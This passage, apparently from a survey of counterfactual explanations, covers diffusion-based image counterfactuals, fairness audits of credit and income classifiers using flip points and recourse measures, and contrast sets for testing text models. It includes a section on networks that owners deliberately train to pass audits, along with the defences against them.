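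If a change flips the prediction but a person can't interpret it, an auditor can conclude that the image is at most that far from the decision boundary. The flip doesn't show which visible features the model uses, or that it ignores the sensible ones. A simple follow-up is to apply the same change to other networks trained independently on the same data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between models to features that both have learned, so a change that flips several networks' predictions probably exploits a pattern in the data. If it flips only one network's prediction, the cause is more likely a quirk of that network's weights.

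In the same work, Ilyas and colleagues warn that forcing an explanation to look natural can hide features the model uses. They argue that making explanations both readable and faithful requires changing how the model is trained, and adversarially trained models do have more readable gradients. The image explainers described next leave the model as it is and filter the changes instead, so this objection applies to all of them.

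### Steering a photograph to another class

Most recent image explainers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The model can produce a new realistic image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, or a variation of a photograph by starting from that photograph with some noise added. An explainer can use the classifier's gradient to push the variation towards another class.

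Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced this approach with a method called DiME. To make a serious face count as smiling, for instance, it works as follows:

1. Mix the photograph x with random noise ε to get z = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where a smaller α means more noise. DiME starts at step 60 of a 200-step noise schedule, so much of the original survives.
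2. Remove all the noise from a copy of z. The classifier has only learned from clean images, so it can't judge z itself.
3. Show the clean copy to the classifier. Compute a penalty that is high when "smiling" gets a low probability or when the copy looks unlike the original, and find the gradient of that penalty.
4. Remove one step of noise from z and shift the result against the gradient, towards a smile and towards the original face.
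5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

If the prediction hasn't flipped by then, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier, going from 8 to 10 to 15, and then stops. Tracing the gradient back through every denoising step would take too much memory, so DiME uses the mixing formula from step 1 as a shortcut and divides the clean image's gradient by √α. The method is still slow because cleaning a copy at each of the 60 steps takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the diffusion model. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced a faster version, FastDiME.

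*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes the same team's next method, ACE, which uses the diffusion model as a filter. ACE runs an ordinary adversarial attack, but the diffusion model adds a little noise to the image and removes it again before the image reaches the classifier. This removes static-like changes, so the attack has to find a change that survives the filter, such as a different mouth. ACE then restores the original photograph everywhere except the regions that changed most. It needs about 500 passes per image.

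Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduce the "smooth counterfactual explorer" (SCE) in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They argue that a realistic image can still be an adversarial example, because a classifier's score has small local bumps even among natural-looking images. SCE therefore trains a second network to imitate the classifier with a smoother score, and follows that network's gradient until the original classifier's prediction flips. It restores unchanged regions after every step instead of once at the end. When it makes a second counterfactual for the same photograph, it blocks the changes used in the first, so if the first removed a hat, the second has to change something else.

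Work on restricting the edited area continues. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions the diffusion model may alter.

### How ACE, DiME and SCE compare

Bender and colleagues tested all three methods on classifiers with known shortcuts. A smile detector has learned to use a copyright watermark, a classifier of tissue images uses the hospital each image came from, and a classifier meant to judge the brightness of a small square uses the larger background. All numbers in the table are percentages.

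| Classifier | Explainer | Flipped | Confirmed | Sparsity | Diversity | Dominant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 70.0 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 81.7 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 103.9 |
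| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 33.6 | 64.8 |

"Flipped" is the share of attempts that changed the prediction. "Confirmed" is the share of those flips that also flipped a second network, which was trained to imitate the first but started from different weights. Sparsity is high when one attribute changes much more than the rest, and diversity is high when two counterfactuals for the same image change different attributes. The last column compares how often the explainer changed the dominant feature, such as one that covers many pixels, with how often the model relied on it most, and 100 is ideal.

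The first two columns need to be read together because not every flip was confirmed. On tissue images, DiME flipped 93% of predictions and SCE only 53%, but fewer than half of DiME's flips were confirmed. About 41% of DiME's attempts therefore produced a confirmed flip, compared with 53% for SCE and 16% for ACE. On ordinary smile photographs without a tag, the order is reversed, with about 97% for ACE, 91% for DiME and 75% for SCE. The older methods work well when the feature is a mouth and the classifier has no planted shortcut.

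The bias towards small features is the most dangerous fault for an audit. Changing the small square produces a smaller pixel distance than changing the whole background, so a method that minimises pixel distance tends to change the square. DiME never changed the background in its successful flips, although the classifier relied on it. An auditor looking at those images could conclude that the classifier relies on the square, as it should.

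Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's parts one at a time on the square images. Without the smoother network, SCE flipped only 2% of predictions. Without the diffusion model, the share of confirmed flips fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. When SCE no longer blocked earlier changes, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%. Diversity matters because a model can rely on several cues. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE produced one counterfactual with a different hair colour and another with more masculine or feminine features. The second exposed a shortcut that the first did not show.

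SCE's inventors also designed this comparison, and the confirmation test probably favours their method because the test and SCE's search each use a separate network trained to imitate the classifier. Results also depend on a method's settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues first ran DiME on higher-resolution faces, it flipped 41% of predictions, and increasing one weight raised this to 97%. They also measured higher diversity for DiME than for ACE (0.213 against 0.110), but they attribute part of the gap to DiME changing backgrounds that it should have left alone.

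Faces are also an easy subject. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals, ACE succeeded in turning zebras into sorrel horses or the reverse 47% of the time with one distance measure and 81% with another. The choice of explainer also affects how well retraining on the counterfactuals works.

### When the generator adds or hides features

A diffusion model learns which features occur together in its own training images. If the smiling people in those images often wear lipstick, an edit that adds a smile may also add lipstick, even if lipstick doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. Jeanneret and colleagues found that denoising can change a person's hairstyle when the target is the smile, so ACE restores the regions outside its mask.

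The generator can also hide a feature the classifier relies on. ACE's filter removes fine-grained patterns by design, so if the classifier relies on a faint scanner trace, the filter may remove that too. A generator trained on images without a certain artifact may be unable to produce it. In both cases the explainer either fails or finds some other change that flips the prediction, and the auditor never learns about the main feature.

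A helper model can also make an explanation misleading. The method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) corrects the classifier's gradient with that of a second, adversarially trained classifier to avoid meaningless changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) points out that when the two gradients differ strongly, the result mainly follows the second classifier. The image may then explain the second classifier instead of the one being studied.

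An auditor can check for most of these problems:

- Run the diffusion model on the same photograph with the same noise but without the classifier's gradient. Whatever still changes comes from the generator.
- Undo one edit at a time and query the classifier again. If the prediction stays flipped after the original hair is back, the new hairstyle wasn't necessary.
- Train a classifier with a planted shortcut, like the copyright tag, and see whether the explainer exposes it. This is the best test for hidden features, though it only covers the kinds of shortcut that someone thought to plant.
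- Make the change in the real world and take a new photograph.

Jeanneret and colleagues used new photographs to test biases suggested by ACE's counterfactuals. Many counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the prediction flipped. Other counterfactuals suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. These tests on individual photographs don't measure how often the classifier makes such mistakes. But the generator can't have caused the effects, because it wasn't used to make the new photographs.

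### Physicians reading counterfactuals

A programmer may see that something changed in a medical image without knowing whether it matters. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) therefore worked with dermatologists to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model slightly altered skin images to change the classifiers' predictions, and the dermatologists identified the medically meaningful differences.

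The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so it is clearly a shortcut feature. Skin texture is harder to judge, because sun damage changes it and also raises the risk of melanoma.

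The method can only find changes that the generator can draw and the physician notices. A single counterfactual may also change several things at once. If a spot gets darker while the skin around it turns pinker, the description alone doesn't show which change flipped the prediction. Colour balance is easy to test separately by adjusting it in a real photograph and running the classifier again, but skin texture is much harder to change by itself.

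### Do people find shortcuts nobody told them about?

Explanations often look convincing to someone who already knows what is wrong with the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more realistic case in which the user doesn't know. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and examined whether explanations revealed them.

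"Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation" tested whether three types of explanation can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal: heatmaps of important pixels, scores for how strongly a model responds to a named concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the signal wasn't known in advance, especially when it was hard to see, like a background blur. The heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal when it didn't.

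The types tested did not include counterfactuals, but there is some reason to expect them to do better. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and can't highlight something absent. A counterfactual can show all of these directly, because the object grows, moves, changes colour or appears. But someone still has to notice the change, and a slightly sharper background is easy to overlook.

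There is little evidence from people. The user study in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tested readability and found that the paper's images had more meaningful features than those of two earlier methods. The SCE paper by Bender and colleagues replaced the user with a program that knows the correct labels, partly so that explanations wouldn't score well just for matching what people expect. This makes the comparison repeatable, but a person, unlike the program, might get tired or miss a faint edit.

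The 2025 work with Delzer did include a human judge in one experiment, on the images of squares. The judge saw each original next to its counterfactual and decided whether to add the counterfactual to the training data, and retraining with these decisions improved the classifier. This task is easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues studied, because the judge had to know what defines the class but didn't have to work out what the model was using instead.

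## Auditing decisions about people

A flip point shows what one person would have to change to get a different prediction. Lenders and regulators usually ask a broader question, such as whether a model treats women differently from men with similar records. To answer it, an auditor computes flip points for a whole group and looks for what those points have in common.

### The group audit, step by step

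Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe a procedure that starts from a table with one row per person and one column per feature:

1. Look for redundant columns, and consider retraining the model without them.
2. Compute the closest flip point for every person. If the question concerns particular features, compute constrained flip points instead.
3. Subtract each person's record from their flip point to get the flip direction. Stack these into a matrix, one for the people the model classified correctly and another for the rest.
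4. Rank the features by influence, using a pivoted QR decomposition of the matrix.
5. Look for features that change together, using principal component analysis.
6. Count how often each feature differs between a person and their flip point.
7. For a feature that shouldn't matter, such as gender, give everyone the opposite value and run the model again. Where the prediction stays the same, compare the margins before and after. Where it changes, repeat steps 4 and 5 on those people's flip directions.

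Pivoted QR decomposition orders columns by how much each one adds to those already picked. It picks the largest column, subtracts the part of every other column that is proportional to it, and repeats with what is left. Near-copies of earlier columns end up last. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of features that varies most across the rows. Features whose coefficients in that sum have the same sign tend to rise and fall together.

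The loan model with score 3x + 4y − 20 shows why an auditor needs both pivoted QR and principal component analysis. Applicants at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the flip directions (2.4, 3.2), (1.56, 2.08) and (1.68, 2.24). Pivoted QR picks y first because its column is larger, then subtracts from the x column the part that y accounts for. Every change in x is three quarters of the change in y, so nothing is left and x looks irrelevant. Principal component analysis returns the mix (0.6, 0.8), which shows that both features matter.

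Like the closest flip point, the results of both tools depend on the units of each feature. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average row first, which hides any change that everybody shares, so the average flip direction is worth examining too.

### Redundant features in the FICO model

Step 1 mattered for the FICO credit histories, which cover 10,459 people and 23 features. Pivoted QR flagged three features as the most redundant: the number of months since the person last opened an account, the number of accounts ever 90 or more days overdue, and the number of credit checks in the past six months, excluding the last week. The credit-check feature is nearly the same as another one that includes the last week.

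Yousefzadeh and O'Leary dropped the three redundant features before training the network that rated the credit applicant discussed earlier. They also trained a similar network on all 23 features, and the three redundant ones were the most influential in flipping its predictions.

This is probably because nearly identical columns leave the weights poorly determined. If two columns almost always agree, weights of +5 and −4 have nearly the same effect on ordinary records as a single weight of +1. A search that changes only one of the columns then moves the score four or five times as fast as it should, and anyone who wanted to game the model could do the same.

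The 23-feature network also did worse on the test data, at 70.8% against 72.9%. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one network of each kind and about 2,100 test records.

In the individual case, a more recent missed payment seemed to count in the applicant's favour. The group audit of the 20-feature network found the same pattern. For flips from bad to good risk, the months since the last missed payment had one of the most negative coefficients in the first principal component. The cause may be the way the data are coded. The applicant's instalment loan burden appears as −8, which can't be a real percentage and is presumably a code for missing information. If people who have never missed a payment also have a negative code in the months column, the network would learn to associate lower numbers with good risk.

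### A credit card bill of minus $2.3 million

The second audit covers a network that predicts whether credit card customers will default on their next payment. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained it on data about 30,000 customers, and it classified 81.8% of the test set correctly. Person 1 is a 24-year-old married woman with a university degree, a credit limit of $20,000 and a current bill of $3,913. The network predicts that she will default.

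Changing any one of four features could flip this prediction. Her credit limit would have to be $118,040, her payment two months ago $24,750 instead of $689, her education "other", or her current bill −$2,310,000, meaning the bank owed her more than two million dollars. A customer whose bill is zero has nothing to default on, but the training data contained no examples that would have taught the network this.

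The bill is too far outside the data to be a useful threshold, but it shows that the current bill has almost no effect on this customer's prediction. This is strange for a model of credit card default, and the test accuracy did not reveal it.

Across all customers, the most influential features were the bills from three and five months earlier, and age was the least influential. Only about 0.5% of people had a closest flip point with a different gender. That is mildly reassuring, but the figure depends on the distance measure. If switching gender counts as a large change, the closest flip point will rarely have a different gender, even when gender affects the score. The swap in step 7 is a better test because it changes gender regardless of how large a change that counts as.

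They also tested the audit on a bias they had created by removing 70% of customers under 35 from the training data. This group had made up about 52% of customers. A new network trained on the remaining data classified 80.8% of the unchanged test set correctly. Age rose from the least influential feature to the third most influential, and being younger now made a prediction of no default less likely. The audit therefore found the bias, and they then reduced it by retraining.

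### Race and gender in an income model

The third network predicts whether people in the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, earned more than $50,000 a year. It classified 86.1% of the test set correctly. The first person in the test set is a 25-year-old Black man who left school after 11th grade and works 40 hours a week as a machine operator. The network correctly predicts that he earned $50,000 or less, with a score of 0.9989.

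Changing only his race moves that score by no more than 0.0007, which looks like neutrality. The closest flip points give a different picture:

| Race in the record | Education | Age at the flip | Weekly hours at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Free to change | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Asian | Free to change | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| Black | Held at 11th grade | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Asian | Held at 11th grade | 32.4 | 42.4 |

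In all four flip points, he is also a married man working in technical support. When education is allowed to change, it rises to 12th grade and race makes little difference. When education is held at 11th grade, the prediction flips at 17 years above his real age if he is Black, but at only 7 years above it if he is Asian.

The score did not show this because it levels off near 1. Far from the decision boundary, even a large difference in distance changes the score very little, so an auditor who compares only scores can overlook it. Still, this is one man, and a search that stopped at a local minimum could account for part of the gap. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude only that race can be influential for people with little education. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison for everyone in that group to find out how often it is.

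The gender analysis covered a whole group, people born in Mexico. Among them, 40% of the women had a closest flip point that was male, while fewer than 1% of the men had one that was female. Some of those men had high incomes, and changing their gender to female flipped the prediction to low income. In the first principal component of the flips to high income, being female, never having married and having capital losses had some of the most negative coefficients.

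The network may well be accurate here, because 99% of these women did earn $50,000 or less, so gender may be a useful feature for predicting incomes in 1994. Relying on gender becomes a problem if a lender uses the predictions to approve loans, because a woman would need a better record than a man to be approved.

### How far each group has to go

An auditor can also compare the distances between groups. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) defines recourse as a rejected person's ability to get a better decision by changing something, and measures it by the person's margin. A group's recourse is the average margin of its rejected members, and the unfairness is the difference between two groups' averages.

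Equal treatment by the usual measures doesn't guarantee that this difference is small. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model approves everyone whose income is above a threshold and rejects everyone else, and its decisions are always correct. Two groups have the same average income, exactly at the threshold, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The model rejects half of each group. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, rejected people are on average 0.8 below the threshold in one group and 1.6 in the other.

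The gap in this example comes from how incomes are distributed, not from a fault in the classifier. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks may sometimes be a better remedy than a different model.

The average can also hide discrimination, because it covers only people the model rejects. Suppose a group has two rejected members, each at distance 4. If the lender unfairly rejects two more people at distance 1, the group's average falls from 4 to 2.5, and its recourse seems to improve. Auditors should therefore report rejection rates alongside the distances.

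An audit that measures distances only for people in the training data can greatly overstate how much a fix has narrowed the gap between groups. Gupta and colleagues trained support vector machines, a type of classifier with an explicit margin, with a penalty on that gap. On four datasets, the penalty reduced the gap by 51% to 100% on the training data, but by only 0% to 55% on new people. Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

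In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested this question on five credit and income datasets, using 3,357 counterfactuals. One common correction, reweighting, gives rare combinations of group and outcome more weight in training. In a logistic regression on the FICO data, it equalized approval rates for creditworthy people with short and long credit histories. Across the datasets, however, the average extra distance for disadvantaged groups rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121, a small increase on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

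They recommend a different correction, which duplicates or drops training examples near the decision boundary. It did better on several measures of recourse. On the Adult data, though, it made the models 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to correctly identify a high earner when that person was a woman as when that person was a man, which is outside the paper's fair range of 0.8 to 1.25.

Their most useful result for auditors is that the gap depended on the search method. Looking up the nearest approved person in the data produced larger gaps than an evolutionary search, which builds new profiles and keeps improving the best ones. The evolutionary search found almost no gap in distance on any dataset. A lookup overestimates the margin most where approved people are scarce, so if few of them resemble the members of a disadvantaged group, it will show a gap even when the true margins are equal.

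Even when two groups need equally large changes to flip a decision, those changes may not take equal effort. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) notes that groups can differ in their ability to act on the same advice. Working five more hours a week is harder for someone with small children and no childcare than for someone without children.

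### Unequal margins at equal accuracy

For people who already have the correct prediction, a short distance is the problem, because a small error in their data could flip it. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call it robustness bias when one group is significantly closer to the decision boundary than the others. For a change of size τ, they measure it as the difference between two shares:

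| share of the group with a margin above τ − share of everyone else with a margin above τ |

The comparison between groups includes only people the classifier labels correctly. In one illustration, a classifier gets every example right, but a change of size τ can flip its predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A classifier with a different boundary also gets every example right, but the same change can flip its predictions for 30% of each group. Because both classifiers are equally accurate, comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the first one's disparity between groups.

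They computed margins for image classifiers on four datasets, two of them containing faces. They used attacks such as DeepFool for upper bounds and a method based on adding random noise for lower bounds. In almost all cases, some subgroup was less robust than the rest. In one example, a change of size 0.5 altered the predicted age group for a photograph of a Black woman, while a photograph of a white man withstood a change of the same size. (Nanda and colleagues agree with critics that predicting age from faces is a flawed task, and use it only as an illustration.)

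The two group measures can conflict. A correctly rejected applicant who is far from the boundary has a stable prediction but poor recourse, and moving the boundary closer improves recourse but makes the prediction less stable. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) finds that constraints that equalise predictions between groups can also reduce the average distance to the boundary, which makes predictions easier to flip. An auditor should therefore report distances to the boundary separately for accepted and rejected people.

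### Why swapping one attribute misses proxies

Step 7 of the group audit automatically passes any model that doesn't take gender as an input, since swapping an applicant's gender can't change the prediction. This is a serious limitation because the model may still discriminate through a proxy, a feature or combination of features from which gender can be guessed, such as occupation together with working hours.

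When a language model screens job applications, an auditor can change the name at the top of a CV, leave the rest alone, and compare how often each version gets an interview. This measures the model's response to the name. If the CV also mentions a women's football team or a year of maternity leave, those cues stay in both versions, so the comparison can't show how they affect the model's decision.

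One response is to change the attribute along with every feature it affects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a definition from Kusner and others called counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. To check this, the auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on its causes.

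Suppose that in some region, income in thousands is 30 + 10g + u, where g is 1 for men and 0 for women, and u stands for everything else about the person. A lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40 and never asks about gender. The calculation for a woman who earns 32 has three steps:

1. Work out her u from what she earns. Here it is 2.
2. Set g to 1 and leave u alone.
3. Recompute her income, which becomes 42, and run the lender's model again.

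The model now approves her, so it isn't counterfactually fair, although swapping her recorded gender would have had no effect. ("Counterfactual" has a different meaning here. The altered record is what the causal model predicts for her as a man, and it needn't be close to the original or flip the prediction.)

The result depends on how accurate the equations are. Someone has to decide that gender affects income by 10 and that nothing unrecorded affects several features at once, and the data alone are seldom enough to establish this. People may also disagree about which effects to remove. A lender could argue that income should count whatever caused it, because it determines whether a borrower can repay.

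Causal links between features also change how far each group is from approval. In the loan model with score 3x + 4y − 20, an applicant at (0, 0) who can change only x has to raise it by about 6.7 to be approved. If each extra unit of x also raises y by half a unit, as a higher income might raise savings, then raising x by 4 is enough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that whenever features affect each other, plain distances misstate the effort required, and therefore the gap between groups.

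### Using a second classifier to find proxies

*Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes an audit that needs no causal model. The auditor trains a second classifier to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the features the lender uses. For each rejected applicant whose gender it predicts correctly, the auditor generates counterfactuals that the lender would approve, then uses the second classifier to predict the gender of each one. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to a woman called Mary. Seven similar profiles would get the loan, and the second classifier labels five of them as male.

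The applicant's score is the share of counterfactuals that switch group, here 5/7. The auditor compares the average score of rejected women with that of rejected men. To find the proxies, the auditor checks which feature changes accompany a rise in the predicted probability of being male.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues applied this to several datasets, including Adult. They removed gender, age, marital status, race and every feature that correlated noticeably with any of them, which left only six features. The second classifier still predicted gender correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for always predicting "male". Longer working hours were among the features associated with men, and clerical work was associated with women.

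With more features left in, the switching rates for women and men differed by 67 to 74 percentage points in all seven ordinary models. With the six features, the difference ranged from 18 to 92 points, so removing correlated features helped some models and not others.

These numbers are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove discrimination, as Cornacchia and colleagues sometimes imply. In the Adult data, men worked longer hours and more often had high incomes. So even if a model considered only legitimate qualifications, the changes that would reverse a woman's rejection would make her record look more typical of a man's. Somebody has to look at which features those changes alter and decide whether the lender is entitled to use them.

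The measure's result also depends on how the counterfactuals are generated, and it can conflict with other measures. One model, trained specifically to hide gender, looked the fairest when a genetic algorithm generated the counterfactuals, with a difference of only 8 points. The difference was 54 points when the counterfactuals were real people from the dataset. The same model also had a larger gap between men and women in how often it recognised high earners than any of the ordinary models.

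### Models trained to pass the audit

Everything so far assumes that the model's owner isn't trying to deceive the auditor. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to look fair under a counterfactual search while favouring one group in practice.

The trick exploits searches that follow the gradient and stop at a local minimum. The owner trains the network so that a search from anyone's real record finds only a large change that flips the prediction, of about the same size for both groups. If the owner makes a small, specific adjustment to the record before the search starts, the search finds a much smaller change that flips the prediction. The owner can make this adjustment only for the favoured group. In one example with loan data, the adjustment included making a man half a year older.

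One of their networks predicts whether US communities have a high rate of violent crime. An auditor using Wachter and colleagues' search would find that communities rated high-risk needed an average change of 35.7 to flip the rating if most residents were Black, and 35.3 otherwise. With the hidden adjustment, the second figure dropped to 1.8. The network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so checking accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation. With three other search methods, the adjustment reduced the required change by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, though in one of those cases the auditor would have seen a clear gap between the two groups anyway.

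The 1.8 is measured from the original records, so flips that close had existed all along, and the auditor's search overestimated the distance about twentyfold. The owner had deliberately made the search's upper bound on the margin as loose as possible.

Slack and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Start the search from a randomly altered record.** Even when they trained the network with this search in mind, the advantage shrank from about 20 times to 1.2 times. The manipulated network's accuracy also fell to 75.3%, so cheating became both less effective and more costly.
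- **Let the search change fewer features.** As they reduced the number from 99 to 59, the cheap hidden flips disappeared, with little effect on accuracy.
- **Require a smaller model.** With a quarter of the parameters, the network had much less room for the trick, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

The manipulation also requires the owner to know which search the auditor will use. Keeping the search secret would help, but regulators often publish their tests so that companies know what they must comply with. A published audit can still start its search from random points that nobody knows in advance.

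The most reliable defence is an exact search, because it can't get stuck in a local minimum. The exact methods for tree ensembles and ReLU networks wouldn't apply directly to the manipulated networks, which used a smooth activation function. For decisions about loans or bail, a regulator could reasonably require a type of model that an auditor can search exactly.

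## Testing text classifiers with small edits

A text can only change by whole characters or words, unlike an applicant's income, which can change by any amount. A solver therefore can't follow the gradient smoothly from a film review containing "good" to one containing "bad", and there may be no review at which the two classes tie exactly. There are also too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word review has about a million variants that differ in one word and about 475 billion that differ in two.

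A search for the smallest change also needs a distance measure, and text has no good one. Researchers usually use the word-level Levenshtein distance, which counts the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and then adjust it for length. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that researchers often treat a small distance as a sign that a counterfactual is minimal. But the count ignores meaning. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was not good" takes one insertion, while changing it to "I enjoyed the movie", which means nearly the same, takes four replacements.

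In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) define a text's neighbourhood as all texts within a chosen distance of it. They let experts judge the distance, who can tell whether an edit is small but meaningful.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change the prediction

In tests of text models, an edit's effect on the correct label matters more than its size. Edits that change the label test for undersensitivity, and edits that preserve it test for oversensitivity. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) calls these errors "inertia" and "over-flip" when a language model answers a question again after one fact changes.

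A test that uses only one kind of edit can give a bad model a good score. If a model's original answers are right and it ignores every edit, it gets a perfect score on label-preserving edits and zero on label-changing ones. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on an artificial task about which points in a network can be reached from others. Between the 15th and 48th pass through the training data, the model's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 96.8% on label-preserving edits but fell from 62.6% to 20.9% on label-changing edits to the same 345 problems.

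Label-preserving edits can be tiny. *perturber* (2026) gives twelve examples in which a language model's correct answer became wrong after a doubled space, a typing error or a swap of two easily confused words. A separate language model had judged that each edit kept the meaning. (The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.)

A program can make many edits that keep the correct label the same. Edits that change the label are harder to automate because the program must also assign the new correct label, and a program that could do that could already do the task. Gardner and colleagues therefore had people write them.

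### Contrast sets

The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well, in most cases the people who had created it. They listed the skills it was meant to test, picked examples from the test set, and changed each one slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, one sentence says that an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. In DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic, the editors changed "shortest" to "longest", added reasoning steps or swapped the dates of two events. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples required 17 to 50 hours.

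The small edits were meant to stop shortcut features from helping models. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence implies the second, in either the training or the test data. A small edit tends to change the correct answer but leave such words in place, so they no longer help a model predict it.

Unlike a search for counterfactuals, the process didn't involve the model under test. The editors avoided looking at predictions so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. They also kept the edits out of the training data, although other researchers had begun to train on human-edited text.

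Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best performance of the time on each:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
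| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Whom or what does a word refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
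| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the datasets use different scoring rules, but every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The last column is contrast consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. This is stricter than accuracy because a single error fails the whole set. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets everything right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five.

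To check whether the edits had made the examples harder or less clear, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that someone else had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The edited examples were somewhat harder for people too, but this doesn't explain most of the models' drop.

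Small edits exposed a weakness in a grammar parser that attached 95.7% of words correctly on a standard benchmark. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Since there are usually just two plausible answers, it must have given the same answer for both versions in most pairs. Such phrases make up a small part of ordinary test data, so these errors had little effect on the overall score.

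A low score on a contrast set shows that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place near those examples, but a high score may just mean that the editors didn't think of the edits that would have exposed an error.

### How recent language models do

Large language models do better on these tests than earlier models but still make many errors. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, ran OpenAI's o3-mini on the DROP contrast sets. It scored 84.3 on the original questions, and its consistency was 53.5%, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have counted correct answers differently. On CondaQA, a similar test about negation, o3-mini got 45.9% of sets completely right, while people got 81.6%.

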